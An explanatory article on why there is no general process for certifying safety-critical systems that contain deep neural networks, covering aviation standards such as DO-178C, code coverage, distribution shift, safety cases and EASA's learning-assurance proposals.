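# Certifying deep neural network systems: why there is no general process and which conditions are widely accepted

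## What does it mean to certify a system that contains a neural network?

Certification is written assurance from an independent party that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. Aircraft, trains and many medical devices need certification or a similar official approval before they enter service, as do cars in much of the world. Some of these machines now contain deep neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a computer has tuned on examples, rather than from rules written by an engineer. Networks handle tasks for which nobody knows how to write good rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera picture. The established methods for approving safety-critical software rely on written rules, so they work poorly for trained networks.

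### Requirements, evidence and judges

The definition of certification above follows *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO writes many of the standards that companies have to meet, but it doesn't issue certificates. Companies get those from outside certification bodies. Another independent body may check the certification body, a process ISO calls accreditation. In aviation, the certifier is a public authority, which is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the EU.

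For large aeroplanes, for example, section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe and that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable". The manufacturer gathers analyses, test results and records of how it developed the system, and the FAA judges this evidence. A means of compliance connects the evidence to the requirement. It is a method that the regulator accepts for showing that a product meets the requirement. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out "acceptable means, but not the only means" for section 25.1309, so a manufacturer may propose another method. The FAA may also ask for more, even from a manufacturer that followed the document exactly, if it learns that doing so would not satisfy the rule.

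EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017) accepts the industry standard DO-178C as a means of compliance for software. DO-178C lists objectives for the development process, activities that satisfy them, and the evidence a developer should have at the end. A company that prefers a different route has to meet the same requirements, reach an equivalent level of software safety, and get EASA's approval for the particular product. A neural network developer with no accepted method to follow can therefore still argue its own case, and may well succeed, but that success doesn't give the next developer a published method to follow.

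Certificates also differ in what they cover. People usually associate the word "certification" with ISO 9001, according to IAF's *What is certification* (2021). An ISO 9001 certificate covers an organisation's management system and does not show that any particular product is safe. Product certification checks the product itself against its requirements. Approval of a development process falls between the two. EASA lets a developer of airborne software reuse a process set up under the previous edition of the standard if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced software at least as critical for a certified product, but the new product still needs its own approval. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, its preliminary guidance for neural networks in aviation, also sets objectives for the system and separate provisions for the organisation that builds or deploys it.

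### How risk sets the rigour

Aviation regulators require more rigour for an aeroplane's flight controls than for its coffee pot. There are five assurance levels, A to E, based on how bad a failure would be. In the table below, the severities and probabilities are the FAA's for large aeroplanes, and the letters follow SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017). The last column gives the number of DO-178C objectives at each level, as listed in *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells software-verification tools.

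| Severity of failure | Typical effect on people | Allowed probability per flight hour | Level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aeroplane | $10^{-9}$ or less (extremely improbable) | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-7}$ (extremely remote) | B | 69 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ (remote) | C | 62 |
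| Minor | Discomfort | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-3}$ (probable) | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E | 0 |

The probability is an average over all aeroplanes of a type. Engineers estimate how many times the failure condition will occur during the fleet's operating life and divide by the total hours the fleet will fly. One occurrence in a billion hours is equivalent to one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aeroplane.

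Such thresholds come from accident records and a fair amount of judgement. The FAA's *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011), which covers small aircraft, derives one for single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds. In restricted visibility, these had about one fatal accident per $10^4$ flight hours from operational and airframe causes. Roughly a tenth of these accidents came from failures of the aeroplane's systems, which gives $10^{-5}$ per hour. The FAA then assumed about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aeroplane and split the allowance equally, so each may occur at most once in $10^6$ hours. The main system involved then needs only level C, whereas it needs level A in commuter aircraft, whose catastrophic failures must stay below $10^{-9}$ per hour.

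For software, level A sets how rigorously the developer must work, and is not a measured failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers can calculate the failure probability of a mechanical or electronic assembly from the known failure rates of its parts, but Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that there is no agreed way to do the same for design errors. The FAA adds that exhaustive testing of a complex system is either impossible, because nobody can list all its states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. The severity of a possible failure therefore determines how rigorously the developer must specify, review and test, and the regulator takes that rigour as grounds for confidence. At level A, 33 of the 71 objectives require independence, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking.

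For the same reason, a network's error rate per picture cannot be compared directly with the figures in the table. A detector that misreads one picture in a hundred may be used in an aeroplane where a second sensor, a pilot or a simple cross-check catches the mistake. The $10^{-9}$ figure applies to the catastrophe, and the FAA expects designers to assume that any single component will fail.

### From training data to a deployed network

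A neural network is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and puts out numbers, such as one score for "pedestrian" and another for "no pedestrian". The calculation passes through layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds further numbers called biases, and applies a simple fixed operation $\sigma$:

$$z^{(i)} = \sigma\left(W^{(i)} z^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)}\right)$$

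Here $z^{(i-1)}$ is the output of the previous layer, and $W^{(i)}$ and $b^{(i)}$ are the weights and biases of the current layer. A common choice for $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Call its two inputs $u$ and $v$ and its two outputs $A$ and $B$; all biases are zero:

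$$p = \sigma(u + v), \quad q = \sigma(u - v)$$
$$r = \sigma(p + 3q), \quad s = \sigma(2q - p)$$
$$A = r, \quad B = -2r - s$$

For the inputs $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, both $p$ and $q$ equal 1, $r$ equals 4 and $s$ equals 1. The outputs are $A = 4$ and $B = -9$, so if the larger score decides, the first answer wins. Changing one weight, the $-2$ in the last line, to $2$ raises the second output to 7, and the second answer wins. The program that does the multiplying and adding is still the same. A real network has millions of weights that no engineer picked individually, so a reviewer can read every line of the code and still have little idea what the network will do with a given picture.

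Training sets the weights. In supervised learning, the most common kind for a task like this, people label a large collection of pictures with the right answers. The network processes the pictures, a cost function measures how far its outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. Developers keep some labelled pictures out of training and test the finished network on them to estimate generalisation, which is the network's performance on data it was not trained on.

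After training, developers usually freeze the network so that its weights no longer change. EASA calls this offline learning, in contrast to online learning, in which the weights keep changing during operation. Freezing at least gives a regulator a fixed network to examine. But the network in the vehicle may differ slightly from the trained one, because developers often have to convert it to run on the vehicle's computer. EASA therefore distinguishes the "trained model" from the "inference model", the version that runs in the vehicle. Inference means feeding the network an input and computing its output.

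### A network that looks for pedestrians

Suppose a carmaker trains a neural network to spot pedestrians in camera images, so that the car brakes if the driver does not. The carmaker intends the system for country roads in daylight, in dry weather or light rain, at up to 70 km/h. These conditions are the system's operational design domain. Under EASA's version of the concept, the developer should give the range of each operating parameter, how its values are distributed within that range, and how the parameters depend on one another. For example, the safe speed may be lower in rain than in dry weather.

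The production environment is whatever the car encounters after approval, including low sun, a dirty lens, a child in a carnival costume, and drivers who leave the system on after dark.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained and tested on and the data it meets in use. It can do harm even when every single picture falls inside the operational design domain. Write $P$ for the mix of situations in which the network works, and $\ell(f(x), y)$ for the penalty when the frozen network $f$ sees picture $x$ and the right answer is $y$. The average error is

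$$R_P = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[\ell(f(x), y)\right]$$

A test estimates $R$ for the mix of conditions in the test set, but safety depends on $R$ for the mix on the road. Suppose the carmaker extends the domain to include night driving, and the network misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. If 5% of the test pictures show night scenes, the measured miss rate is just under 2%. If half the encounters on the road happen at night, the real miss rate is 10.5%, even though the network's weights are the same and every picture is within the stated conditions.

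Crash records from real cars also show that a good average can hide a condition in which the system does not reduce crashes. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared the records of cars with and without pedestrian braking. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) reports 27% fewer pedestrian crashes for equipped cars across all light conditions combined, but no difference at night on roads without streetlights.

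A subtler problem arises when the description of the domain omits a parameter that turns out to matter. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that falls within the stated domain only because the developer described the domain incompletely. Clothing could be such a parameter. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that the garments that make people stand out to human drivers may make them invisible to automatic braking. A carmaker that specified light, weather, road and speed would have no reason to exclude a road worker in a reflective jacket. Both IIHS findings concern the braking system as a whole, so neither shows that a neural network caused the failure, but a network trained on few examples of such jackets could fail in the same way.

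### The safety case

With a system like this, the carmaker has to combine its test results, domain description and assumptions into something a judge can assess. One common form is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, says such arguments connect a claim like "the system is safe" to verifiable evidence, assumptions and rationale.

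For the pedestrian detector, the top claim might be that the car brakes for pedestrians reliably enough on country roads in daylight. A narrower claim would support it, that the network detects a person early enough for the car to stop, with test results as evidence. The test results support that claim only if the test pictures resemble what the car encounters on the road, and under distribution shift they don't. A safety case at least makes this assumption explicit, so a sceptical reviewer can challenge it.

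*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) works through a full example of a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system with a learned component. The argument follows AMLAS, a published method for assuring machine-learning components, which prescribes 34 separate documents and other artefacts. SMIRK only assists a driver, on rural roads, and its developers built it as a demonstrator in a simulator. The safety claim is limited to those conditions, and a safety case for a production car would have to establish much more.

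### What is missing

Regulators have approved individual systems that contain neural networks, including some medical imaging software, but there is no agreed general process for certifying them. Such a process would consist of published requirements, with accepted means of compliance, that any developer could follow at whatever level of rigour the risk calls for. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers, mostly with transport in mind, and concluded that no certification method, in the sense of third-party written assurance, existed for machine-learning software. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. However, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, still describes the agency's certification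 guidelines as under development and finds that developers lack further guidance on how to define an operational design domain.

Research papers can give a different impression because many present "certified" networks. Kwiatkowska and Zhang, for example, use certification to mean a mathematical guarantee about individual decisions, such as a proof that no small change to one picture alters the network's answer. Formal verification is the less ambiguous name for this. A regulator may accept such a proof as evidence, but it covers only the property and inputs that someone specified, and it doesn't mean that an independent party has judged the car.

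Two conditions that a general process would have to include recur in drafts and standards across several sectors. The first is robustness under uncertainty, which means that the network's output should stay acceptable when its input is disturbed or unusual, and that the system should cope when the network has little basis for an answer. The second is demonstrated behaviour in use that differs from training, which requires evidence of how the network performs in the production environment and not only on data like its training data. The conditions overlap. For example, a pedestrian in a reflective jacket on an unlit road tests both.

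## Why do existing software standards not fit a trained network?

For airborne software, regulators rely on the disciplined development process described in DO-178C. Much of that process consists of people reading the software and confirming that every part traces to a written requirement. In a trained network, the code they would read is mostly a few lines of arithmetic, and the behaviour is encoded in the weights.

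### From requirement to code and back

For example, a system requirement might be to warn the crew when the aeroplane is low and the landing gear is not down. Software engineers turn this into a high-level requirement, such as that the software shall sound the warning within half a second of the aeroplane descending below 500 feet with the gear up. Low-level requirements then specify the details, such as what to do if two altimeters disagree, so that a programmer can write the code without further information. Testers write tests from the requirements and run them on the finished program.

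DO-178C requires developers to record the links between these steps in both directions. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, summarise the principle as tracing every line of code to a requirement and vice versa. Engineers can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find code that no requirement calls for.

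Some design decisions have no parent requirement. For example, a programmer may average the altimeter reading over ten samples to suppress noise, which slightly delays the warning. In DO-178C this is a derived requirement, and the developers must report it to the safety engineers, who judge whether the delay matters.

If the software has to find pedestrians, a carmaker can still write a high-level requirement, such as a maximum miss rate at 40 metres. But the carmaker can't break this down into lower-level requirements, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The definition would have to include a person in a wheelchair and a child whose head just shows above a parked car, but exclude a life-size photo of a model on a bus-shelter poster. Gariel and colleagues, who worked on detecting other aircraft, contrast cameras with radar. Engineers understand the physics of radar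 well enough to model each step from the emitted pulse to the detection. Camera detection involves too many unknowns to model this way, so they train a network and analyse its performance statistically.

The developer therefore supplies examples, which serve as part of the specification but cover very few of the possible inputs. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues) gives the example of a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each with $2^{24}$ possible colours. That allows $2^{24 \times 512 \times 512}$ different pictures, a number with about 1.9 million digits. Most of them are noise, but the meaningful ones still far outnumber those in any collection. Also, if the collection is the specification and contains no wheelchairs, a network that misses wheelchairs meets its specification. Somebody therefore has to write separate requirements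 for the data, so that a reviewer can check whether the collection is complete.

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, consider it practically impossible to trace automatically tuned weights to the functions that a network performs. A single weight contributes to the scores for a cyclist, a lamp post and an empty road. Derived requirements are at least as much of a problem. For example, training may have led the network to rely on the shadow under a person's feet. That amounts to a design decision, but nobody made it and nobody can report it to the safety engineers.

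### What code coverage measures

To judge whether they have tested enough, testers check that each requirement has a test, then measure which parts of the code those tests ran. Code that no test ran may do something nobody intended, or a test or requirement may be missing.

DO-178C grades this measurement, called structural coverage, by assurance level. At level C the tests together must execute every statement in the program. Level B adds decision coverage, so every yes-or-no decision must come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the landing-gear warning sounds if the gear is up and the aeroplane is either low or descending fast:

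| Test | Gear up | Low | Descending fast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 are enough for decision coverage, but neither involves a fast descent, so a mistake in the code that checks for one could go unnoticed. MC/DC needs all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the gear, 1 and 3 only in the height, and 3 and 4 only in the rate of descent, and the warning changes within each pair. For a decision with $n$ conditions, MC/DC takes at least $n + 1$ tests, while testing every combination takes $2^n$.

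These measures work because ordinary software stores its behaviour in its branches. A network usually has almost none. The small network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang, with inputs $u$ and $v$ and scores $A$ and $B$, comes to three statements in matrix form:

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x), \quad k = \sigma(W_2 h), \quad y = W_3 k$$

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

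Here $x$ holds the two inputs and $y$ the two scores. Any input, such as $u = 1$ and $v = 0$, runs all three statements and gives 100% statement coverage. Changing the $-2$ in $W_3$ to $2$, as before, leaves both the code and the coverage the same. But the original network never scores $B$ above $A$, while the changed one scores $B$ above $A$ for every input except those where both scores are zero. The two programs therefore give opposite answers for three quarters of the plane of possible inputs.

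Writing $\sigma$ as an explicit branch ("if the number is negative, return zero") hardly helps. With $u = 0$ and $v = 1$, the first layer computes $u + v = 1$ and $u - v = -1$, so a single test exercises both branches of a shared function for $\sigma$. The branch decision has only one condition, so the same test also achieves MC/DC, the measure for level A.

The same thing happens with networks of realistic size. Dmitriev and colleagues cite the DeepXplore project, in which "a single randomly picked test input" reached 100% code coverage. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, report the same problem from the helicopter and avionics industry. Full coverage is useful for showing that the program contains no unused code, but it is almost no evidence that the network recognises a pedestrian. Researchers have proposed measures that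 count activated neurons rather than executed statements, but none has yet become an accepted replacement.

### The same assumptions outside aviation

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Both separate random hardware failures from systematic failures such as design errors. They address systematic failures by prescribing development methods whose rigour rises with the risk, much as DO-178C does. IEC 61508 grades risk reduction by safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. ISO 26262 has its own scale from A to D, where D is the strictest, the reverse of the order used in aviation.

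*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes the software part of ISO 26262 as a cascade of requirements with tracing and several levels of testing. A network breaks that cascade in the same place as in DO-178C. ISO 26262 also has a gap of its own, because it covers only hazards from components that fail. A pedestrian detector may overlook a road worker in a reflective jacket even when every chip and line of code is working as designed. ISO wrote a companion document, ISO 21448, for such hazards. According to Delseny and colleagues, the railway software standard EN 50128 recommends artificial intelligence only for software without a safety integrity requirement, for tasks such as predicting faults.

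### What industry found missing in 2021

Engineers who wanted to use networks drew up two lists of what the standards lacked. One came from a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write many of the technical standards for American and European aviation. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), usually called the Statement of Concerns, compares the existing software, hardware and system standards with a typical machine-learning development. The European edition, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021), describes itself as a gap analysis of why the existing standards "cannot be reliably used".

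According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee found that the standards do not address behaviour specified by data, or the uncertainty that comes with it. The committee was concerned that gaps in the training data would cause unintended behaviour that ordinary verification would struggle to find and that neither designers nor users could explain. It also saw a problem where networks connect to conventional equipment, which has to work with outputs whose quality engineers can describe only statistically.

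The other list is the white paper by Delseny and colleagues, from a French-Canadian research programme called DEEL. Its contributors included Airbus, Renault and the French railway company SNCF, so these were not people looking for reasons to keep networks out. They considered only networks that stop learning before they enter service, and still found seven main challenges. Engineers have since made the most progress on data and the least on verification:

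| Challenge in the DEEL white paper | Meaning | Progress since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic assessment | Estimating how often the network will be wrong in use | Open: EASA has an objective for quantified limits on the error, but researchers are still looking for practical ways to meet it |
| Resilience | Continuing to operate after a fault or error | Partial: designers can add monitors and second networks |
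| Specifiability | Describing the task completely in requirements | Partial: written requirements for the data and the operational design domain fill some of the gap |
| Data quality and representativeness | Having data without defects that match the conditions of use | Largely addressed on paper: EASA has objectives and developers have tools, though proof of representativeness remains hard |
| Explainability | Making the behaviour understandable to people | Partial: EASA expects extra safety measures where full insight is out of reach |
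| Robustness | Coping with abnormal, unknown or slightly altered inputs | Partial: methods exist, with limits on network size and on the kinds of disturbance |
| Verifiability | Showing that the network meets its requirements | Open: code coverage has no accepted substitute |

Part of this progress comes from tracing something other than the weights. Gariel and colleagues point out that if training and operation are deterministic, a network's output depends only on five things: the training code, the initial weights, the training data, the code that runs the network, and the input image. Developers can record versions of the first four and reproduce the network exactly. If it makes a mistake, they can then look for the training images that may have caused it, although this doesn't tell them what any weight does.

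The committee is also writing a new standard, ED-324, which adds guidance for machine learning without replacing DO-178C. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists it as under development. A research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

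### Can developers stretch the old standards?

*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, expects no change to the European regulation if networks stop learning before use, because the regulation hardly mentions technology and only requires, roughly, that equipment perform its function safely under all foreseeable conditions. The survey locates the gap in the standards one level below the regulation, which do not give enough guidance for a complete demonstration. New standards might still be unnecessary if DO-178C can be interpreted creatively enough to cover trained networks.

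Dmitriev and colleagues worked out such a reading for low-criticality systems. They borrowed from DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C for companies that design software as an executable model, such as a diagram of a control loop, and derive the code from the model. In their scheme, training takes place before software development begins, so the trained network is treated as a finished model and counts as the low-level requirements. It can serve as requirements because it consists of simple arithmetic, which a programmer can implement exactly and check the code against. The high-level requirements stay in ordinary language, so testers can test them as usual.

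If a network's weights are treated as low-level requirements, someone has to show that millions of them are correct and trace to the high-level requirements. But DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, where the worst outcome of a failure is minor. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet every applicable objective at that level, and they appear to be right. A sceptic could fairly reply that this is possible because level D omits the checks that a network would fail.

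They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits for things like databases. The developer would then have to verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents, which they consider impossible for a large network.

The avionics company Collins Aerospace brought to the FAA a level D network for a product that recommends a cruising altitude, which the pilot can accept or reject. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, a document it uses to settle questions that existing guidance doesn't cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can accommodate a network.

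Existing standards can fit this network, but Collins deliberately chose an easy case. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needed too much computation, and an engineer can presumably run that algorithm to find the right answer for any input. Collins therefore had a specification, and the lack of one is the hardest part of the pedestrian problem. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Collins engineer Kyle Ford as saying that "the goal was to test the certification path itself", which took more than a year of work with the FAA.

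### Reading runway signs

A task for which no such algorithm exists is a harder test of the idea. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel designed a hypothetical system that finds airport signs in camera pictures while an aeroplane taxis. The assurance level depends on how the output is used. If the system only reads signs aloud to the pilot, level D is enough. If it warns the crew and then brakes before a forbidden area, it needs level C. If it steers an aeroplane without a pilot, it needs level B or A.

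The team built the level D version, which had to recognise signs up to 75 metres away with a precision of at least 95%. They chose both figures arbitrarily. A flight simulator supplied 500 labelled pictures from four airports, and the team used 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. They also tested the network on about 50 frames of real scenes from YouTube cockpit videos, which they later added to the training data. They reviewed the training pictures as if they were requirements, and ran the tests on an ordinary PC rather than on aircraft hardware. The project demonstrated the paperwork more than the network's performance, which was reasonable because the paperwork was in doubt.

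For level C the objectives on low-level requirements apply, and the team needed something new. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, added a second network and a monitor. The networks have different architectures and programming languages, and different people built them with pictures from different flight simulators. Each reports the type of sign and draws a box around it. The monitor compares the boxes by their overlap:

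$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area common to both boxes}}{\text{area covered by either box}}$$

If the networks disagree on the type of sign, or if the overlap falls below 0.32, the monitor marks the output as invalid. The team chose 0.32 so that the system would still give an answer more than 95% of the time.

The team then went through 23 objectives that DO-178C and its supplement add at level C. It met 14 directly and addressed 4 by testing the network itself instead of the final code on the aircraft computer. For the remaining 5, it relied on the second network and the monitor. These 5 include tracing the low-level requirements, identifying the derived ones and measuring statement coverage, where requirements could not be linked to code. The team did not find a way to trace requirements to a network or measure its coverage. It argued instead that an undiscovered error in one network matters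 less if another network would disagree.

That argument depends on the two networks making independent mistakes. Suppose each misreads one sign in a hundred. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread the same sign once in 10,000 cases. If the second network also makes one in ten of the first network's mistakes, both misread the same sign once in 1,000 cases. Using different simulators and different developers should help, but both networks learned from simulated pictures, and a wet sign in low sun might confuse both in the same way. The scheme also lets developers build each network to level D inside a level C system. EASA might not accept this because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

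Instead of measuring code coverage, the team tagged each picture with the conditions it shows and counted the pictures per condition. Their published count lists 552 pictures, including 96 in fog and 48 in snow. Every kind of weather appears in the data, which statement coverage could not show. But the data requirements name three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day, and three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways offset. That makes 1,296 combinations, so more than half of them must have no picture.

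Other developers have narrowed the task. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a runway detector at level C with an allowed failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per approach. The network trains on every runway it will encounter in operation, which its developers call healthy overfitting. This approach requires a complete list of the objects the network must detect, which an airline can compile for runways but a carmaker cannot compile for pedestrians.

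The autonomous version of the sign reader is still future work, and the monitor is one reason it will be difficult. A warning system can stay silent when its networks disagree, because a pilot is still reading the signs. An aeroplane without a pilot needs an answer even then, or at least a safe place to stop. The permitted failure rates at levels A and B are also far lower, and two networks that share even a small fraction of their mistakes will not come near $10^{-9}$ failures per hour.

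FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) describes an attempt by GE researchers to reach level A by a different route. It builds on the Overarching Properties, three broad claims meant to be sufficient for approval without a fixed list of development steps. The developer has to show that the intended function is correct and complete, that the product performs it under foreseeable conditions, and that anything else in the product has no unacceptable effect on safety. This approach removes the objectives on tracing and code coverage, but the reason for them remains, because supporting the last claim still requires finding out what else the network learned.

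## How far has aviation come towards a process for approving neural networks?

Developers have reached level D by reinterpreting DO-178C, and level C by also using a second network and a monitor. EASA has instead drafted a process for trained networks, and a joint industry committee is writing a similar standard, but neither is finished. The FAA prefers to settle each case with the applicant before generalising.

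### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from requirements to code, and the right side runs back up through tests of the code, the system and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for learning, making a W, and calls this process learning assurance. The first half of the W ends with a trained and tested model on a development computer. In the second half, developers convert that model to run on the aircraft and test it again.

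One of EASA's worked examples, prepared with the company Daedalean, is a visual landing guidance system. Suppose its network has to find the runway in a camera image. The developers first define the conditions in which it must do so. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain of the part that contains the network. A pilot would describe the first by visibility, approach angle and distance to the runway. The network receives only pixels, so its developers must also consider brightness, blur and dirt on the lens. This step produces written requirements and a review showing that the network's domain covers all the conditions the system may encounter.

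Next, the developers write requirements for the data, such as where the pictures come from, how accurate the labels must be and how many approaches are needed in each kind of weather. Collecting enough data can be a large job. According to Evans, Iris Automation flew more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its optical detection software. The developers then divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the network, and a test set.

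This division is easy to get wrong. If a team films 40 approaches and sorts the individual frames at random, nearly identical neighbouring frames end up in both the training set and the test set, so the test result looks better than it should. Assigning whole approaches to one set or another avoids this, and assigning whole airports is stricter. The evidence from this step is a record of where each picture came from, who labelled it, which set it belongs to and how well the sets cover the domain.

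Before training, the developers fix the network's architecture, its cost function and the performance they expect. They then train it and keep enough records for someone else to repeat the training. They also estimate two kinds of error, bias and variance. Suppose the network reports how far the aeroplane is to the side of the runway's centreline. Its expected squared error for a picture $x$ has three parts:

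$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y - f_D(x))^2\right] = \left(\bar{f}(x) - m(x)\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}_D\left[f_D(x)\right] + s^2$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $f_D$ is the network trained on data set $D$, $\bar{f}$ is the average of the networks that different data sets would produce, $m(x)$ is the average right answer for $x$, and $s^2$ is the noise in the answers. The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. If the true distance is 10 metres, and networks trained on different samples of flights output 12 metres on average with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 1. More flights of the same kind would help little, and the developers would need a different network or a new kind of data.

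Developers measure the trained model's error on the test set and compare it with the requirement. EASA also expects evidence that small fluctuations in the image do not change the output much, that the model still works in adverse conditions, and that its error on new data stays within a stated limit.

The developers then convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, record what each conversion step changed, and repeat the main tests there. An independent reviewer confirms that they used the right data for each purpose. After that, the network goes into the landing system, and conventional system tests complete the W-shaped process.

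This process lets a reviewer trace an image from the camera to the test report, which is real progress, but nobody can yet trace a requirement to the network's weights. EASA also often states what a developer must show without having settled how to show it. It describes its suggested methods as "anticipated" means of compliance, to be completed with results from research such as MLEAP, a project on generalisation, data completeness and robustness. EASA warns in its concept paper that following the guidance doesn't guarantee approval.

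### Keeping the trained behaviour on the aircraft computer

Most of the evidence from the first half of the W concerns the trained model, but the aeroplane runs the inference model instead, which may differ from it. Developers may store the weights with fewer digits to save memory, remove connections that seem to do little, or translate the network into another programming language.

Even a faithful translation can change the results, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A processor that adds a neuron's inputs in a different order may therefore produce a slightly different score.

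Storing weights with fewer digits usually matters more. Suppose all weights lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the developers store each as a whole number from $-127$ to $127$, which the system divides by 127 to recover the approximate weight. Rounding then changes a weight by up to 0.0039. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum could shift by as much as 3.9 if every rounding error had the same sign. If the errors are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.07 or less. Developers have to check how the conversion affected their particular network, because the worst case is too pessimistic to be of much use and the typical shift is not guaranteed.

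One useful check compares scores. Let $f$ be the trained model and $g$ the inference model, and suppose no score differs between them by more than $\varepsilon$. If $f$ scores answer $A$ above answer $B$, then

$$g_A(x) - g_B(x) \geq f_A(x) - f_B(x) - 2\varepsilon$$

The conversion therefore cannot reverse the answer where $A$ leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a lead of 0.3 is safe, but a lead of 0.1 is not. The developers can then concentrate on the pictures with smaller leads. The hard part is showing that $\varepsilon$ holds for every picture in the domain, not only those in the test set.

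Comparing accuracy is not enough to show that the inference model behaves like the trained model. Suppose the trained model misses the runway in 100 of 10,000 test pictures, and the inference model misses it in a different 100. Both are 99% accurate, but their outputs differ on 200 pictures. The safeguards engineers built around the trained model's weaknesses may not cover those of the inference model.

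The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) makes this step sound easier by separating the model, "which is just a mathematical function", from the implementation, "which is entirely traditional". That is reasonable if a programmer implements exactly the function that the developers tested. But if the developers compress the network after testing it, the aircraft runs a different function, which needs its own evidence.

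### EASA's proposed rules

A concept paper isn't law, but on 10 November 2025 EASA took a step towards binding requirements with NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It responds to the requirements of the EU AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes the proposal's subjects as AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses.

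EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

| AI level | Name | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user interaction and no link to decisions |
| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | Supports a person who gathers information, analyses it or decides |
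| 2 | Human-AI cooperation or collaboration | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Advanced automation | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

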